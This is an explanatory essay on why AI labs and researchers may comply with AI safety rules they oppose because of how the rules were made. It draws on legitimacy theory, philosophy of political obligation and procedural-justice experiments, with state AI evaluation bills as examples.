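# When labs and researchers accept AI rules they disagree with because of how the rules were made

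## What it means to accept a rule one disagrees with

AI safety rules are meant to limit the harm advanced AI systems can do, by requiring companies to test their models, publish safety plans, report accidents or hold back a release. Legislatures make some of these rules, and standards bodies, industry groups and the companies themselves make others. Most have opponents among the people they apply to, and some of those opponents follow them anyway. One explanation is that they think the rule was made fairly, meaning that someone heard their objections, the right people decided, and they could read the reasons. Political scientists and psychologists have long studied this kind of acceptance among ordinary citizens, but they have studied it less among AI companies and researchers.

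In an invented case, a state legislature is considering a bill that would require every frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) to give each new model to an outside evaluator before release. One lab opposes the bill. Its witnesses tell a committee that testing will delay each release by six weeks, that evaluators may leak trade secrets, and that the tests will miss the dangers that matter. The committee publishes a reply to each objection and still recommends the bill. After the bill passes, the lab gives its next model to an evaluator, and the release is delayed by six weeks.

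Massachusetts has come close to imposing a rule that OpenAI disagrees with. In July 2026 its Senate passed a requirement that leading labs undergo independent reviews of their models' catastrophic risks at least once every 120 days, as Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. Evaluators would check whether the models could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or cause $1 billion in property damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. OpenAI objected that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the risks lawmakers fear. No lab has had to comply yet. On 6 December the provision was still in a conference committee, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, and it will lapse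 if the two chambers do not agree by 5 January.

### Five reasons to comply

The invented lab's executives may obey because they fear a fine, or bad headlines after an accident with an untested model. They may expect to earn more, since a hospital might pay more for a model that comes with an outside evaluator's report. The committee's replies may have persuaded them that testing is a good idea. The lab may obey out of habit, because its legal department turns every new statute into a checklist and nobody asks whether to obey. Or the executives may still think the law is a mistake and follow it because they respect how the legislature made it. Only this last motive is acceptance because of the procedure, and any of the other four could produce the same six-week wait.

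In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), an article on why states obey international rules, Hurd distinguishes three motives: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate and deserves obedience. Those who obey from fear should comply less when the enforcer is not watching, so a fearful lab would start skipping tests if the state cut its inspection budget. Those who obey out of self-interest keep recalculating and stop when they find a better option. A lab that tested to win hospitals' business would therefore start skipping tests if hospitals lost interest in evaluators' reports. People who believe the rule is legitimate would still have a reason to comply in both cases.

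Hurd's notion of legitimacy is broader than respect for procedure, because the belief that a rule is legitimate can rest on its substance as well as on its source or the process behind it. Hurd also argues that someone who has internalised a rule has redefined their own interests to fit it, so it makes no sense to speak of legitimacy overriding interest. This makes it hard to explain how a lab could accept a rule that it still opposes. Presumably its executives have internalised a more general principle than the testing law, that one abides by decisions the legislature reaches in this way, and they can hold to it while still thinking the tests a waste of six weeks.

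A lab has no beliefs apart from those of the people in it, so speaking of the lab's reason for accepting a rule is a simplification. Hurd makes a similar one for states and admits that it is contentious. The general counsel may respect the legislature, while the head of product worries about the fine and the safety team wanted the tests all along. "The lab's reason" is shorthand for whichever of these motives determined the decision.

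Compliance also depends on more than motives. Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, tested how Danish farmers' compliance was affected by calculated, normative and social motives, as well as by awareness of the rules and the capacity to follow them. They found that awareness played a critical role. A willing lab could still break the testing law because its staff misread which models the law covers, or because no qualified evaluator was available.

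### Agreement, acceptance and legitimacy

Agreement is the judgement that a rule's content is right, which the lab never made. Acceptance is the willingness to treat a decision as settled and follow it, whether or not one agrees. A lab that accepts the law can still openly ask for its repeal next year, as the losers of an election campaign for the next one, but looking for ways around the law in the meantime is inconsistent with acceptance. Compliance is conduct that meets the rule, whatever the motive. A lab complies without accepting if it submits its model while its lawyers look for a loophole. Acceptance without compliance is also possible, as with the lab that was willing to follow the law but could not find an evaluator.

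Legitimacy has two senses that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive concept, which concerns what people believe about an authority, from a normative one, which concerns whether the authority's power is justified. It traces the descriptive concept to the sociologist Max Weber. The testing law has perceived legitimacy if the executives believe the legislature was entitled to pass it, and normative legitimacy if the legislature actually was. The executives might wrongly think that only Congress may regulate AI, or they might defer to a legislature that had no right to pass the law.

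A rule can have either kind of legitimacy and still be bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for the philosopher John Rawls, legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice, so institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. A lab can therefore say, without contradicting itself, that the testing law is bad and that the legislature had the right to pass it.

People can also see a decision as legitimate for reasons that have little to do with how it was made. Gibson, Lodge and Woodson (2014), in *Legitimacy, Losing, But Accepting*, note that the US Supreme Court can get most citizens to accept rulings they disagree with, and ask what symbols such as the robe, the gavel and the cathedral-like building contribute to that acceptance. A lab might likewise defer to a legislature more because of its symbols than because of the hearings it held.

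The procedural arrangement is how the decision was actually made: who got a hearing, who voted, what reasons the committee gave, and whether anyone can appeal. Perceived procedural fairness is how fair those affected judge that arrangement to be. Two labs can attend the same hearing and disagree about how fair it was, and the one that got the bill it wanted will probably remember the chair as more even-handed. Anyone studying what a better procedure would achieve has to distinguish the procedure from the labs' opinion of it, because a legislature controls only the procedure.

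Outcome favorability is how closely a decision matches what a person or organisation wanted, whether or not they wanted it out of self-interest. If the lab opposed testing, the law was an unfavorable outcome, whether the lab's reason was that delay costs money or that it believed a clean report would give the public a false sense of safety.

### Who disagrees, and with what kind of rule

A dissenter here is a lab, researcher or group that still thinks a rule is wrong after its makers have settled it. The term describes a view of one rule, not a general temperament. OpenAI and Google oppose the Massachusetts reviews, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, while Anthropic has called the same proposal the strongest AI legislation in the country. Yet OpenAI prefers a uniform state standard modeled on that of Illinois, which already requires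 a yearly third-party audit, and it has also endorsed a federal plan for outside reviews, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It objects to how often and how deeply evaluators would look under the Massachusetts proposal. Its head of state policy compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together, Ryan reported.

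Frontier labs are the most visible dissenters because such rules require the most of them, but others object too. Open-weight developers publish their models' numerical parameters for anyone to download, and may see little sense in repeated reviews of models they can no longer withdraw. Researchers at a lab may dislike the law, or the policy their employer adopts to meet it. Academics may worry that a rule written for giant companies will also cover their own experiments. Campaign groups mostly want stricter rules. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to US Senate leaders. They called the labs' recent transparency commitments a step forward, but "ultimately only voluntary", and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

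Some people disagree with a rule because they think it is too strict and others because they think it is too weak, and acceptance looks different in each case. A lab that finds the testing law too strict shows acceptance by testing, but one that finds it too weak can test more than the law requires, so an observer can't infer acceptance from its compliance. For a staff researcher who thinks six weeks is far too short, acceptance becomes hard when the evaluator clears the model. It then means letting the release go ahead instead of leaking the results, refusing to work on the launch or resigning. A campaign group has no model to test, but it can accept the legislature's decision as the one that stands for now while it argues for a stricter law.

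The rules themselves come in several kinds:

- A statute is a law that a legislature passes and the state can enforce; California, New York and Illinois have enacted them for frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.
- A code of practice spells out how companies can meet a broader law, often with a choice about whether to sign, as with the European Union's code for general-purpose AI.
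- A technical standard fixes a method or a measurement, such as how to run a particular test, and committees of specialists usually write it.
- A voluntary pledge is a public promise by one company or several, generally with no legal penalty for breaking it.
- A company policy binds the company's own staff, and management can usually rewrite it.

Some rules are much harder to refuse than others. A lab can decline to sign a code or a pledge, but to refuse a state's statute it has to keep its model out of that state or break the law.

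### When the procedure deserves the credit

Saying that a lab accepted a rule because of how it was made is a causal claim, and it is credible only if three conditions hold. The lab must still have opposed the rule's content when the rule-makers settled it. It must have complied even though it could have evaded the rule or left without serious loss. And it must be likely that the lab would not have complied with the same text if the rule-makers had produced it differently.

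Continued opposition matters because both a bill and people's views of it can change during lawmaking. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, lists among the changes to the bill a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company that fought the bill with the larger fine and stopped objecting after the cut may have got what it wanted. Public positions are poor evidence of whether a company still disagrees, because lobbyists have reason to exaggerate opposition while concessions are possible and press offices have reason to announce support afterward.

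Rough arithmetic can show whether a lab could afford to evade a rule. Suppose the six-week delay for testing costs the lab $20 million in sales, the fine for skipping the test is $1 million, and the chance of getting caught is one in two. The expected fine is only $500,000, so fear of the fine cannot explain why the lab tests. But if exposure would also drive away customers worth $40 million, the expected loss from cheating is half of $41 million, or $20.5 million. That is more than the delay costs, so fear of getting caught is enough to explain the testing. Any such estimate has to include the effects on the lab's reputation, its investors and the goodwill of regulators, and outsiders rarely know those figures. A lab could also cheat less blatantly by calling a new model an update, using it only in-house, or hiring an evaluator who asks few questions.

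The hardest condition to check is whether the lab would have accepted the same text if it had been made another way. A legislature passes a given law once, so nobody can see how the lab would have responded without the hearings. The hearings probably changed the text too, so a more generous procedure tends to come with a milder rule. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning volunteers to a procedure and an outcome, which no one can do with a statute and an AI company. Even when the text stays fixed, a lab may accept it for reasons other than the procedure. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005), in *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?*, used an experiment inside a US national survey to examine the legitimacy of institutions alongside partisanship, the rule of law and simple calculation. Respect for the rule of law is hard to distinguish from acceptance based on procedure.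 A lab that would obey any valid statute, even one the legislature rushed through, is complying because it respects the law and not because of the hearings.

Nobody can observe the alternative history, so an actor's motive for complying has to be inferred from other evidence. Hurd considers five ways of doing this and finds none of them conclusive. High rates of compliance are the least useful evidence, because fear, profit and respect can all produce compliance. Stated reasons are better evidence of motive, but people choose them to look good. Excuses can be more revealing. A lab that skips the test but argues that its model fell outside the legal definition is still treating the law as binding, unlike a lab that says the legislature had no right to make the law. Another kind of evidence is who defends an institution under threat, such as whether the lab that lost the original fight over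 the testing law would support a move by Congress to override it. The remaining method is to show that fear and self-interest could not have produced the behaviour, which depends on getting calculations like those above right.

The most persuasive substitute would be a comparison of rules with the same wording but different procedures. Suppose Massachusetts enacts its reviews as currently drafted, as part of an economic development bill, and another state copies the wording after a year of public hearings. If a lab stalled in Massachusetts but cooperated in the other state, under similar fines, that would be decent evidence that the procedure mattered, although the copied law would also be cheaper to obey because the lab would already have paid for a testing team. A regulator could also add a route of appeal without changing the text and see whether evasion fell. Internal memos written before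 the lab had anything to justify would help too.

Comparisons this clear will be rare. Hurd objects to the habit of assuming fear or profit when they are missing, because coercion and self-interest are also claims about motives and need as much evidence as legitimacy does. Neither a lab's praise for the process nor the existence of a large fine is enough evidence, by itself, of why the lab complied.

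## Whether a fair procedure gives a dissenter a reason to comply

The invented lab may wait six weeks because it respects how the legislature made the testing law, but that does not show that the hearings gave it a good reason to wait. Philosophers have debated the same problem for citizens since Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates refuses to escape from prison after an Athenian jury condemns him to death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), none of the many answers is widely accepted. Simmons (2019), in *Obligation, political*, describes sceptics who hold that all or most citizens have no political obligations, even in just states.

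The argument that a fair procedure does supply a reason has four steps:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what the rule should be.
2. They nevertheless need one rule for everybody.
3. A procedure that gives each party its due can settle on a rule without treating anyone as an inferior.
4. So those subject to the rule have a reason to follow it that does not depend on what it requires.

Philosophers call such a reason content-independent. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, defines it as a reason for doing something that rests on facts other than the merits of doing it. Hershovitz (2003) points out in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that a parent can give a child a reason to go to the store with her brother by telling her to go, or a reason not to go by telling her not to. Likewise, if the testing law gives the lab a content-independent reason, the lab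 would have the same reason if the legislature had chosen a test that takes four weeks or eight. Testing might also prevent an accident, but that is a different kind of reason, which the lab would have without any law.

A binding rule is also meant to replace some of the reasons people had before. If the managers count the statute as one more reason to test, weigh all those reasons against $20 million in lost sales and skip the test, they have treated the law as a request. Viehoff calls a reason pre-emptive when it requires people to set aside considerations that would otherwise count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who believe in a duty to obey still think that other moral reasons can outweigh it.

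People disagree about AI testing partly because they differ in background and knowledge, make mistakes, and tend to overrate their own interests. The executives, for example, may honestly exaggerate how much a delay would hurt them. But part of the dispute is factual. If several years of results showed that the tests never caught a danger, the law's defenders could no longer treat its value as a matter of reasonable disagreement. The need for a common rule is strong where an unsafe model could harm people who never chose to use it, or where a lab that tests alone would lose customers to labs that don't. It is much weaker for, say, the layout of a safety report.

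### Consent and fair play

The simplest reason for a dissenter to comply is that it agreed to the procedure in advance. A lab that joins a standards body whose rules let a majority decide can hardly claim that it has no reason to comply when it loses a vote. It is harder to show that a lab consented to a statute. John Locke thought that merely being within a country's territory expressed consent to its government. David Hume replied that, by the same reasoning, a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to obey the captain by staying, even though he can leave only by jumping into the sea. A company has more choice than Hume's passenger because it picks where to incorporate and sell, but leaving a large state could cost it much of its revenue.

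The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers treat voting, or other participation in elections, as consent. Extending this idea to hearings would have the odd result of giving labs a reason to avoid the procedures designed to hear them, since a lab could escape the duty to obey the resulting rules by boycotting the hearing.

Under the principle of fair play, people can owe compliance without having promised it. H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. In 1964 John Rawls added that the scheme must be just and mutually beneficial, and that the person must have accepted its benefits. Simmons quotes both definitions and examines their conditions in *Justification and Legitimacy*. Suppose hospitals start to trust new models because labs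 have them tested. A lab that skips the test and sells to those hospitals profits from trust that its rivals helped build by accepting the delay. On this view, the lab wrongs its rivals more than it wrongs the legislature.

Simmons's argument implies that a lab releasing an untested model takes advantage of the labs that comply, even if that one model won't destroy the hospitals' trust. Simmons gives the example of a town that bans evening lawn-watering to keep up its water pressure, although half the residents could water without lowering it. The ban is inefficient, but a resident who waters anyway still takes advantage of the neighbours who comply.

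A stronger reply is that the lab never accepted the benefit. Simmons imagines a mad doctor who kidnaps someone and injects a drug that makes the victim cleverer and stronger. The victim benefits without having accepted anything. When people cannot avoid a benefit, Simmons thinks they owe something in return only if they consider it worth the burden and know that it comes from other people's cooperation. A dissenting lab will usually not meet the first condition, because it opposed the law on the ground that testing was not worth six weeks.

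George Klosko replies that acceptance is unnecessary if the benefit is indispensable to a satisfactory life and worth the burdens of providing it, and if the benefits and burdens are divided fairly. Protection from a catastrophic accident would presumably qualify, but extra hospital sales would not. The lab, however, denies that the tests protect anyone, so we have to judge the rule's content before we can know whether fair play applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Klosko thinks philosophers should stop describing the duty to obey as content-independent.

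Fair play looks more promising if the scheme is the legal system as a whole. The lab asks courts to enforce its contracts and would call the police if someone stole a model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* accepts that citizens who use services they could have declined may owe something in return, but doubts that this could ground a general duty to obey. Companies seek out such services more than most people do, so the argument may apply better to them. Simmons answers that people commonly think of these benefits as bought with taxes, and a lab would probably see them the same way.

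### An equal say

Thomas Christiano bases the duty to obey on equality rather than benefits. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) argues that justice requires a society to advance its members' interests equally, but that members disagree about what this involves. If some impose their own view, the others have reason to suspect that their interests count for less. A vote in which everyone has an equal say lets people see that the society treats them as equals, even when they think the result is unjust. On this view, as Ten (2011) explains in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, citizens have a duty to obey even a law that gets equality wrong, because obeying is how they treat one another as equals.

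This authority disappears when a law takes away some people's votes or basic liberties, and it weakens when a sizeable group almost never gets its way. A lab that loses one vote on testing is not in that position, though campaigners who lost every vote on AI for twenty years might be. Christiano favours giving such minorities partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. His book also requires that every group's interests be met to some minimum level, and Ten objects that this makes a law's authority depend partly on outcomes again. If a bad enough result for a persistent minority weakens a law's authority, it is hard to see why an equally bad result for anyone else should not.

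Viehoff doubts that disobedience insults other people's judgement. When a lab skips the test because it is useless, the lab's reason is the fact that the test is useless, not the lab's own opinion. If the test works, the lab has no such reason to skip it. Respect for people's capacity to judge doesn't require obedience either, since a society can respect that capacity by protecting free speech and the vote.

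Viehoff's own argument is that friends, spouses and fellow citizens who want to live as equals should not let the stronger party dictate the terms of their life together. When they disagree but need a common arrangement, they can settle it without using their advantages by obeying the result of an equal procedure. This seems the most convincing argument for the conclusion in the lab's case. The lab knows more about its models than anyone else and can release one before an official has read the documentation. If it skips the test, it uses those advantages to settle a question that concerns everyone.

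The argument works only if unequal power did not shape the procedure itself, and lawmakers may fail to meet that condition. If the lab's largest competitor drafted the bill and used donations to get it passed, obeying would mean submitting to that competitor's power. Viehoff also requires mutual concern among the parties, which is easier to imagine between citizens than between a company and the public.

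### Procedures that tend to get things right

A procedure might also deserve obedience because it makes good decisions. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund defends democracy partly on this ground, but he holds that the case for its reliability must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. A review of *The Constitution of Equality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also describes Estlund's theory as constrained by something close to a principle of reasonable public justification. The lab can think the committee was wrong about testing and still think that a committee that hears labs, evaluators and critics is usually right. Legislatures have only a short record of making AI rules, so it is hard to estimate how often they are right.

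Estlund uses what he calls normative consent to explain why reliability creates a duty. If it would be wrong to refuse someone's authority, the refusal has no effect, just as an agreement to become a slave has none. Perhaps a lab whose models could kill many people ought to agree to outside testing, and so must undergo it even if it refuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gopal Sreenivasan has questioned whether consent is needed to explain the duty, because the facts that make refusal wrong may create it directly.

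Joseph Raz gives procedures a smaller role. *The Problem of Authority* asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Raz's answer, the "service conception", is that someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by deciding for yourself. Hershovitz gives the example of a doctor who has authority over an ordinary patient about which medicine to take. A patient who is also a doctor may have no reason to defer, unless worry about his own illness clouds his judgement.

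On this view a law can bind some labs and not others. A small developer with no safety staff would probably do better by following the testing rule. A leading lab may know more about its models than the legislature does, but like the sick doctor it may have distorted judgement, in its case because it hopes to beat a rival. A law can also help experts coordinate, as it helps drivers by settling which side of the road to use. If every lab would gladly test provided the others did, a statute could help them all do what they already had reason to do.

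On Raz's view, the hearings matter only so far as they improve the law or help it coordinate the labs. An excellent statute could bind the labs even if it was rushed, while a useless one might not, however well the hearings were run. Critics regard this as a defect. Hershovitz argues that Raz's test does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the test cannot explain why democratic decisions might give people moral reasons to comply apart from their usefulness. But Raz at least offers an answer when a lab reasonably asks what it gains by deferring to a less expert body.

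### Public reasons and appeals

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how a health insurer can refuse to pay for a treatment in a way that patients have reason to accept. They proposed four conditions. The insurer must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant to meeting patients' needs within limited resources. Patients must be able to appeal, and the insurer must revise its policy when new evidence or arguments call for it. Some form of regulation must ensure that the insurer meets the other three conditions.

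The hypothetical committee meets part of this standard because it published a reply to each objection. To meet the rest, the state would have to let the lab challenge an evaluator's finding and reconsider the six-week requirement if experience showed that two weeks were enough. These conditions better explain what a dissenter can reasonably demand than why the dissenter must comply. A patient who has read the insurer's reasons and lost the appeal may still think the insurer had no right to decide.

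In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (July 2026), Abiri raises a similar objection to private rule-making about AI. The article argues that AI systems already govern people by ranking what they read and sorting their applications, and that good performance does not establish anyone's right to set the systems' objectives. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but in Abiri's view it cannot justify Meta's power to make them.

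Abiri distinguishes "thin" legality, meaning public, stable and consistently applied rules, from "thick" legality, in which a political community makes the rules, gives reasons for them and lets people contest them. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which thin legality alone made even online censorship seem more legitimate to Chinese respondents, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri recommends making AI rules in institutions the public already recognises, explaining them in forms people know, and providing an impartial review that can change the result. Abiri warns that firms can do all of this for show by setting up review boards that change nothing.

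Abiri writes about perceived legitimacy, and showing how to produce it does not show that anyone has a reason to obey. The article treats AI companies mainly as holders of power whose rules need public authority, and hardly at all as opponents of a rule the public has made. The evidence comes from public administration, social media and surveys of citizens. That leaves open whether a lab that lost the argument in a recognised institution would be more willing to comply, or ought to be.

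### Companies, foreigners and people without a seat

Christiano's argument is about people, who have an interest in correcting for others' bias, feeling at home in their society and being affirmed as equals. A corporation cannot feel at home in a society, and it is hard to see how anyone could humiliate it. A committee that refuses to hear the lab loses useful information and may wrong the employees and shareholders whose interests it ignores, but it probably does not wrong the corporation in the way that taking away a citizen's vote wrongs her.

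The lab still has the duty. Its executives are citizens, and if they may not override a fair vote as individuals, they may not do it through a company. Giving the lab a hearing also does not entitle it to extra influence over the result. Marmor argues in *Authority Equality and Democracy* that different principles of equality apply to deliberation and to decision. A committee could therefore give the lab's engineers more time than other witnesses because they know more, and still ignore the company's size when it votes.

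The executives of a lab based abroad had no vote in the state. Theories that base the duty to obey on membership of a society have trouble explaining why foreigners should obey, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consent might explain it. Consent is a good explanation for a foreign lab that chooses to sell in the state, but a poor one for an open-weight developer that does no business there and whose models people in the state can still download. Christiano thinks outsiders have duties to respect the decisions of a reasonably democratic society, but that they should also have some say in what it does to them, for now mostly through negotiation between governments. The foreign developer therefore has some reason to respect the testing law, though presumably a weaker one than a local lab has.

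Other people bear the risk of an accident but have no say in the rules, such as residents of countries that took no part. Suppose six labs and a few officials privately agree on a testing pledge. Simmons observes that the intuitions behind fair play hold even among members of a criminal conspiracy, so the labs may owe it to one another to keep the pledge. People who were left out owe the participants nothing for it and have no reason to treat the question as settled. But their absence doesn't excuse a lab from running the tests, because the tests protect them too.

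### A rule that seems to permit a catastrophe

The hardest case is a dissenter who believes that following the procedure's result will let many people die. Often the dissenter can act on that belief without breaking the law, because a law that permits a dangerous release does not require one. A lab that thinks six weeks of testing is too short can test for longer, and a staff researcher who thinks the evaluator missed something can resign. Obeying the law and preventing the deaths conflict directly when the researcher can stop the release only by breaking into the lab's servers or leaking legally protected secrets.

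If the catastrophe is real, other moral considerations outweigh the reason to comply. On Christiano's account, a vote that permits a grave risk may still have authority, since it need not deny anyone's equality, but that authority can be outweighed. However, the researcher has only a belief that the catastrophe is real. Viehoff notes that everyone could consistently follow the principle "obey unless the decision is in fact unjust", but people who are wrong will apply it as confidently as people who are right. Viehoff also says that people with reason to distrust their own assessment should rely on it less and take into account disagreement with equally reliable people.

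Opponents of stricter rules can also invoke the risk of a catastrophe. A lab that shared OpenAI's worry about delays to cybersecurity models could cite that worry to justify skipping a review in Massachusetts. So sincere fear is not enough to justify disobedience. A dissenter needs evidence that others could check, and the danger must be too close for a court or legislature to deal with in time. Whether people with strong moral convictions hold themselves to this standard is a question for psychologists.

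### Refusing openly and evading in secret

How a dissenter disobeys also matters. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls describes a conflict between the duty to comply with laws passed by a majority and the duty to oppose injustice. He also distinguishes civil disobedience from other kinds of opposition, including breaking a law to bring a test case. The lab could announce that it will release its model untested, publish its reasons and wait for the state to respond. Legislators could then raise the fine, a court could rule on the law, and hospitals could decide whether to buy the model.

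If the lab instead relabels the new model as an update, it takes those choices away from them. Officials go on believing that the law works, and hospitals rely on tests that nobody ran. The lab also exploits what it alone knows, and Viehoff thinks equals should not use that kind of advantage against one another. A lab that rejects the legislature's authority altogether would still have to justify the deception.

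Christiano remarks that people often take a willingness to accept punishment as a sign of good faith, and it may also show a general loyalty to the law. Someone who goes to prison gives convincing evidence of good faith, but a company that pays a $1 million fine to avoid a six-week delay costing $20 million gives very little. A lab that wanted to prove its good faith would also have to give up what it earned in those six weeks.

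## How fair treatment changes reactions to an unwelcome decision

A fair procedure often makes people readier to accept a decision they dislike, whether or not it gives them a good reason to. Psychologists call this the fair-process effect. They first found it in staged trials in the 1970s, and later among litigants, taxpayers, bank employees and laid-off workers. By early 2005, a database of psychological research listed almost 700 articles with "procedural justice" in the abstract (MacCoun 2005, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*).

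### The first experiments

John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, compared two ways of running a trial. In an adversary hearing, as in American courts, each side has a lawyer who gathers evidence and argues the case. In an inquisitorial hearing, which is closer to practice in continental Europe, the court investigates the case itself. A judge decides in both, so Thibaut and Walker distinguished decision control, which is power over the result, from process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments the judge hears. People who bargain with each other keep both. In an adversary hearing they give up decision control but keep process control, and in a purely inquisitorial one they give up both.

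*Voice Content* (Menke, 1990) recounts a 1974 experiment in which Walker, Thibaut and two colleagues varied the procedure and the verdict independently. Students thought the outcome fairer if they won, and also if they had an adversary hearing. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) trace the psychology of procedural justice to this work, which showed that people think a procedure fairer when they can argue their case, even if the result is poor.

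In a later experiment, reported in *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, Lind, Kurtz, Musante and colleagues (1980) put 111 male undergraduates in a position close to a dissenter's. They led each student to believe that he faced a charge of wrongdoing, although he knew he was innocent. The experimenters tried the charge in an adversary or a non-adversary hearing and then announced that the student was innocent or guilty. They asked some students about the trial before the verdict and others after it. The students thought the adversary hearing fairer, and they thought the verdict fairer, more satisfying, more accurate and less biased when it followed an adversary hearing. Besides reconciling students to the verdict, the adversary hearing seems to have changed their opinion of whether it was right, which is closer to agreement than to acceptance.

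*Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes* (LaTour, 1978) tested which features of an adversary hearing make defendants more satisfied. Unlike an investigation by a single official, an adversary hearing has two lawyers, one of them is on the defendant's side, and the defendant chooses that lawyer. LaTour put 99 students who thought they were innocent on trial, adding these features one at a time. Defendants were significantly more satisfied with the hearing, or with a guilty verdict, only when the hearing had all three. If this carries over to lawmaking, a committee that appoints its own expert to explain the labs' concerns will gain less goodwill than one that lets the labs pick their witnesses.

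The procedure people prefer also depends on whether they expect to win. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976) describe in *Procedure* an experiment in which some students knew the evidence favoured them, some knew it was against them, and some did not know. All three groups liked the adversary procedure best, but those with strong evidence were keener than the others to let an official run the case, while those with weak evidence wanted more control for themselves. MacCoun reports that students in European countries with inquisitorial courts also prefer adversary hearings, and that people in Asian countries tend to divide their support between these and mediation.

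### What people count as fair

In 1980, Gerald Leventhal, a psychologist who studied how groups divide rewards, proposed that people judge a procedure fair if it meets six criteria: it treats everyone consistently over time, keeps out self-interest and prejudice, relies on accurate information, allows mistakes to be corrected, reflects the concerns of all the groups affected, and fits their moral standards. These criteria were mostly guesses at the time, as Bobocel and Gosse note in *Procedural Justice* (2015), but evidence for them has since accumulated. Other psychologists added that people want an explanation and want officials to treat them with respect.

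Experimenters have studied voice, the chance to put one's view to the decision-maker before the decision, far more than any other part of fair treatment. People value voice partly because speaking might change the result, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 by setting students a work target. Some students could comment before the experimenter fixed the target, others only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. In Menke's experiment, 104 students took part in a simulated performance appraisal and thought the procedure fairer when their comments could affect the result.

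*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) summarises experiments on several other elements of fair treatment. In a study of neutrality, Lind and Lissak had 120 students play defendants in a mock trial, and some found out that the judge was friendly with the opposing lawyer. Among these students, losers were much less satisfied with the procedure than winners. The gap was smaller when there was no friendship. Winners who thought the judge was against them were especially pleased, presumably because they had won anyway. In a study of consistency, Magner and colleagues gave 64 business students a proofreading task and gave only some of them a resource that made it much easier. Whether the experimenters followed or broke their announced policy for handing out the resource had more effect on the work of the students who did not get it.

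Folger and colleagues changed the rules of a task so that 60 students lost out. The half who believed they would have done better under the old rules were angrier and more resentful than the others, but a good explanation for the change reduced the difference. Explanations also matter to researchers, even those used to rejection. Gilliland and Beckstein surveyed 106 authors who had submitted articles to the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, and found that the quality of the editor's explanation mattered more to how fair the decision seemed to rejected authors than to the others.

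To test the effect of respect, Greenberg paid 102 students fairly or unfairly for clerical work and varied how considerately the experimenter told them about their pay. The students took the most money beyond what they were owed when the experimenter underpaid them and was inconsiderate about it.

The evidence on correcting errors is weaker. Bobocel and Gosse report that when Greenberg asked managers in 1986 to describe fair and unfair appraisals of their work, the managers mentioned the chance to appeal, among other things. But Cropanzano and Konovsky surveyed 204 employees of a pathology laboratory that had introduced drug tests, and found that advance notice, voice and respectful treatment mattered more to employees who thought a positive test would have severe consequences, but a grievance procedure did not. One survey cannot settle the question, but rule-makers should not assume that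 a right of appeal will win over the people with the most to lose.

### Three explanations

Thibaut and Walker explained their results by control, arguing that people want to present their own evidence because they expect it to get them a fairer or more favourable result. On this view, a company values a hearing as a way to influence the bill, and a company that knows it cannot change the bill should care little whether the committee listens. This does not easily explain why the students valued speaking after the target was fixed.

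In 1988 Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed that people also look to a procedure for signs of their standing in the group. If an official listens, is polite and takes their rights seriously, people infer that the group respects them, and this matters to them whether or not they win. The theory predicts that procedure should matter more to those who identify with the group. MacCoun cites several studies that support this. In a survey of union members from different ethnic groups, those who thought their supervisors' procedures were fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisors' decisions. The exceptions were people who identified strongly with a minority and weakly with American society. In two other studies, fair treatment mattered more in conflicts within a group, while getting one's way mattered more in conflicts between groups. Executives who see legislators as outsiders who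 do not understand technology may therefore care less about a courteous hearing than executives who see themselves as the legislators' fellow citizens.

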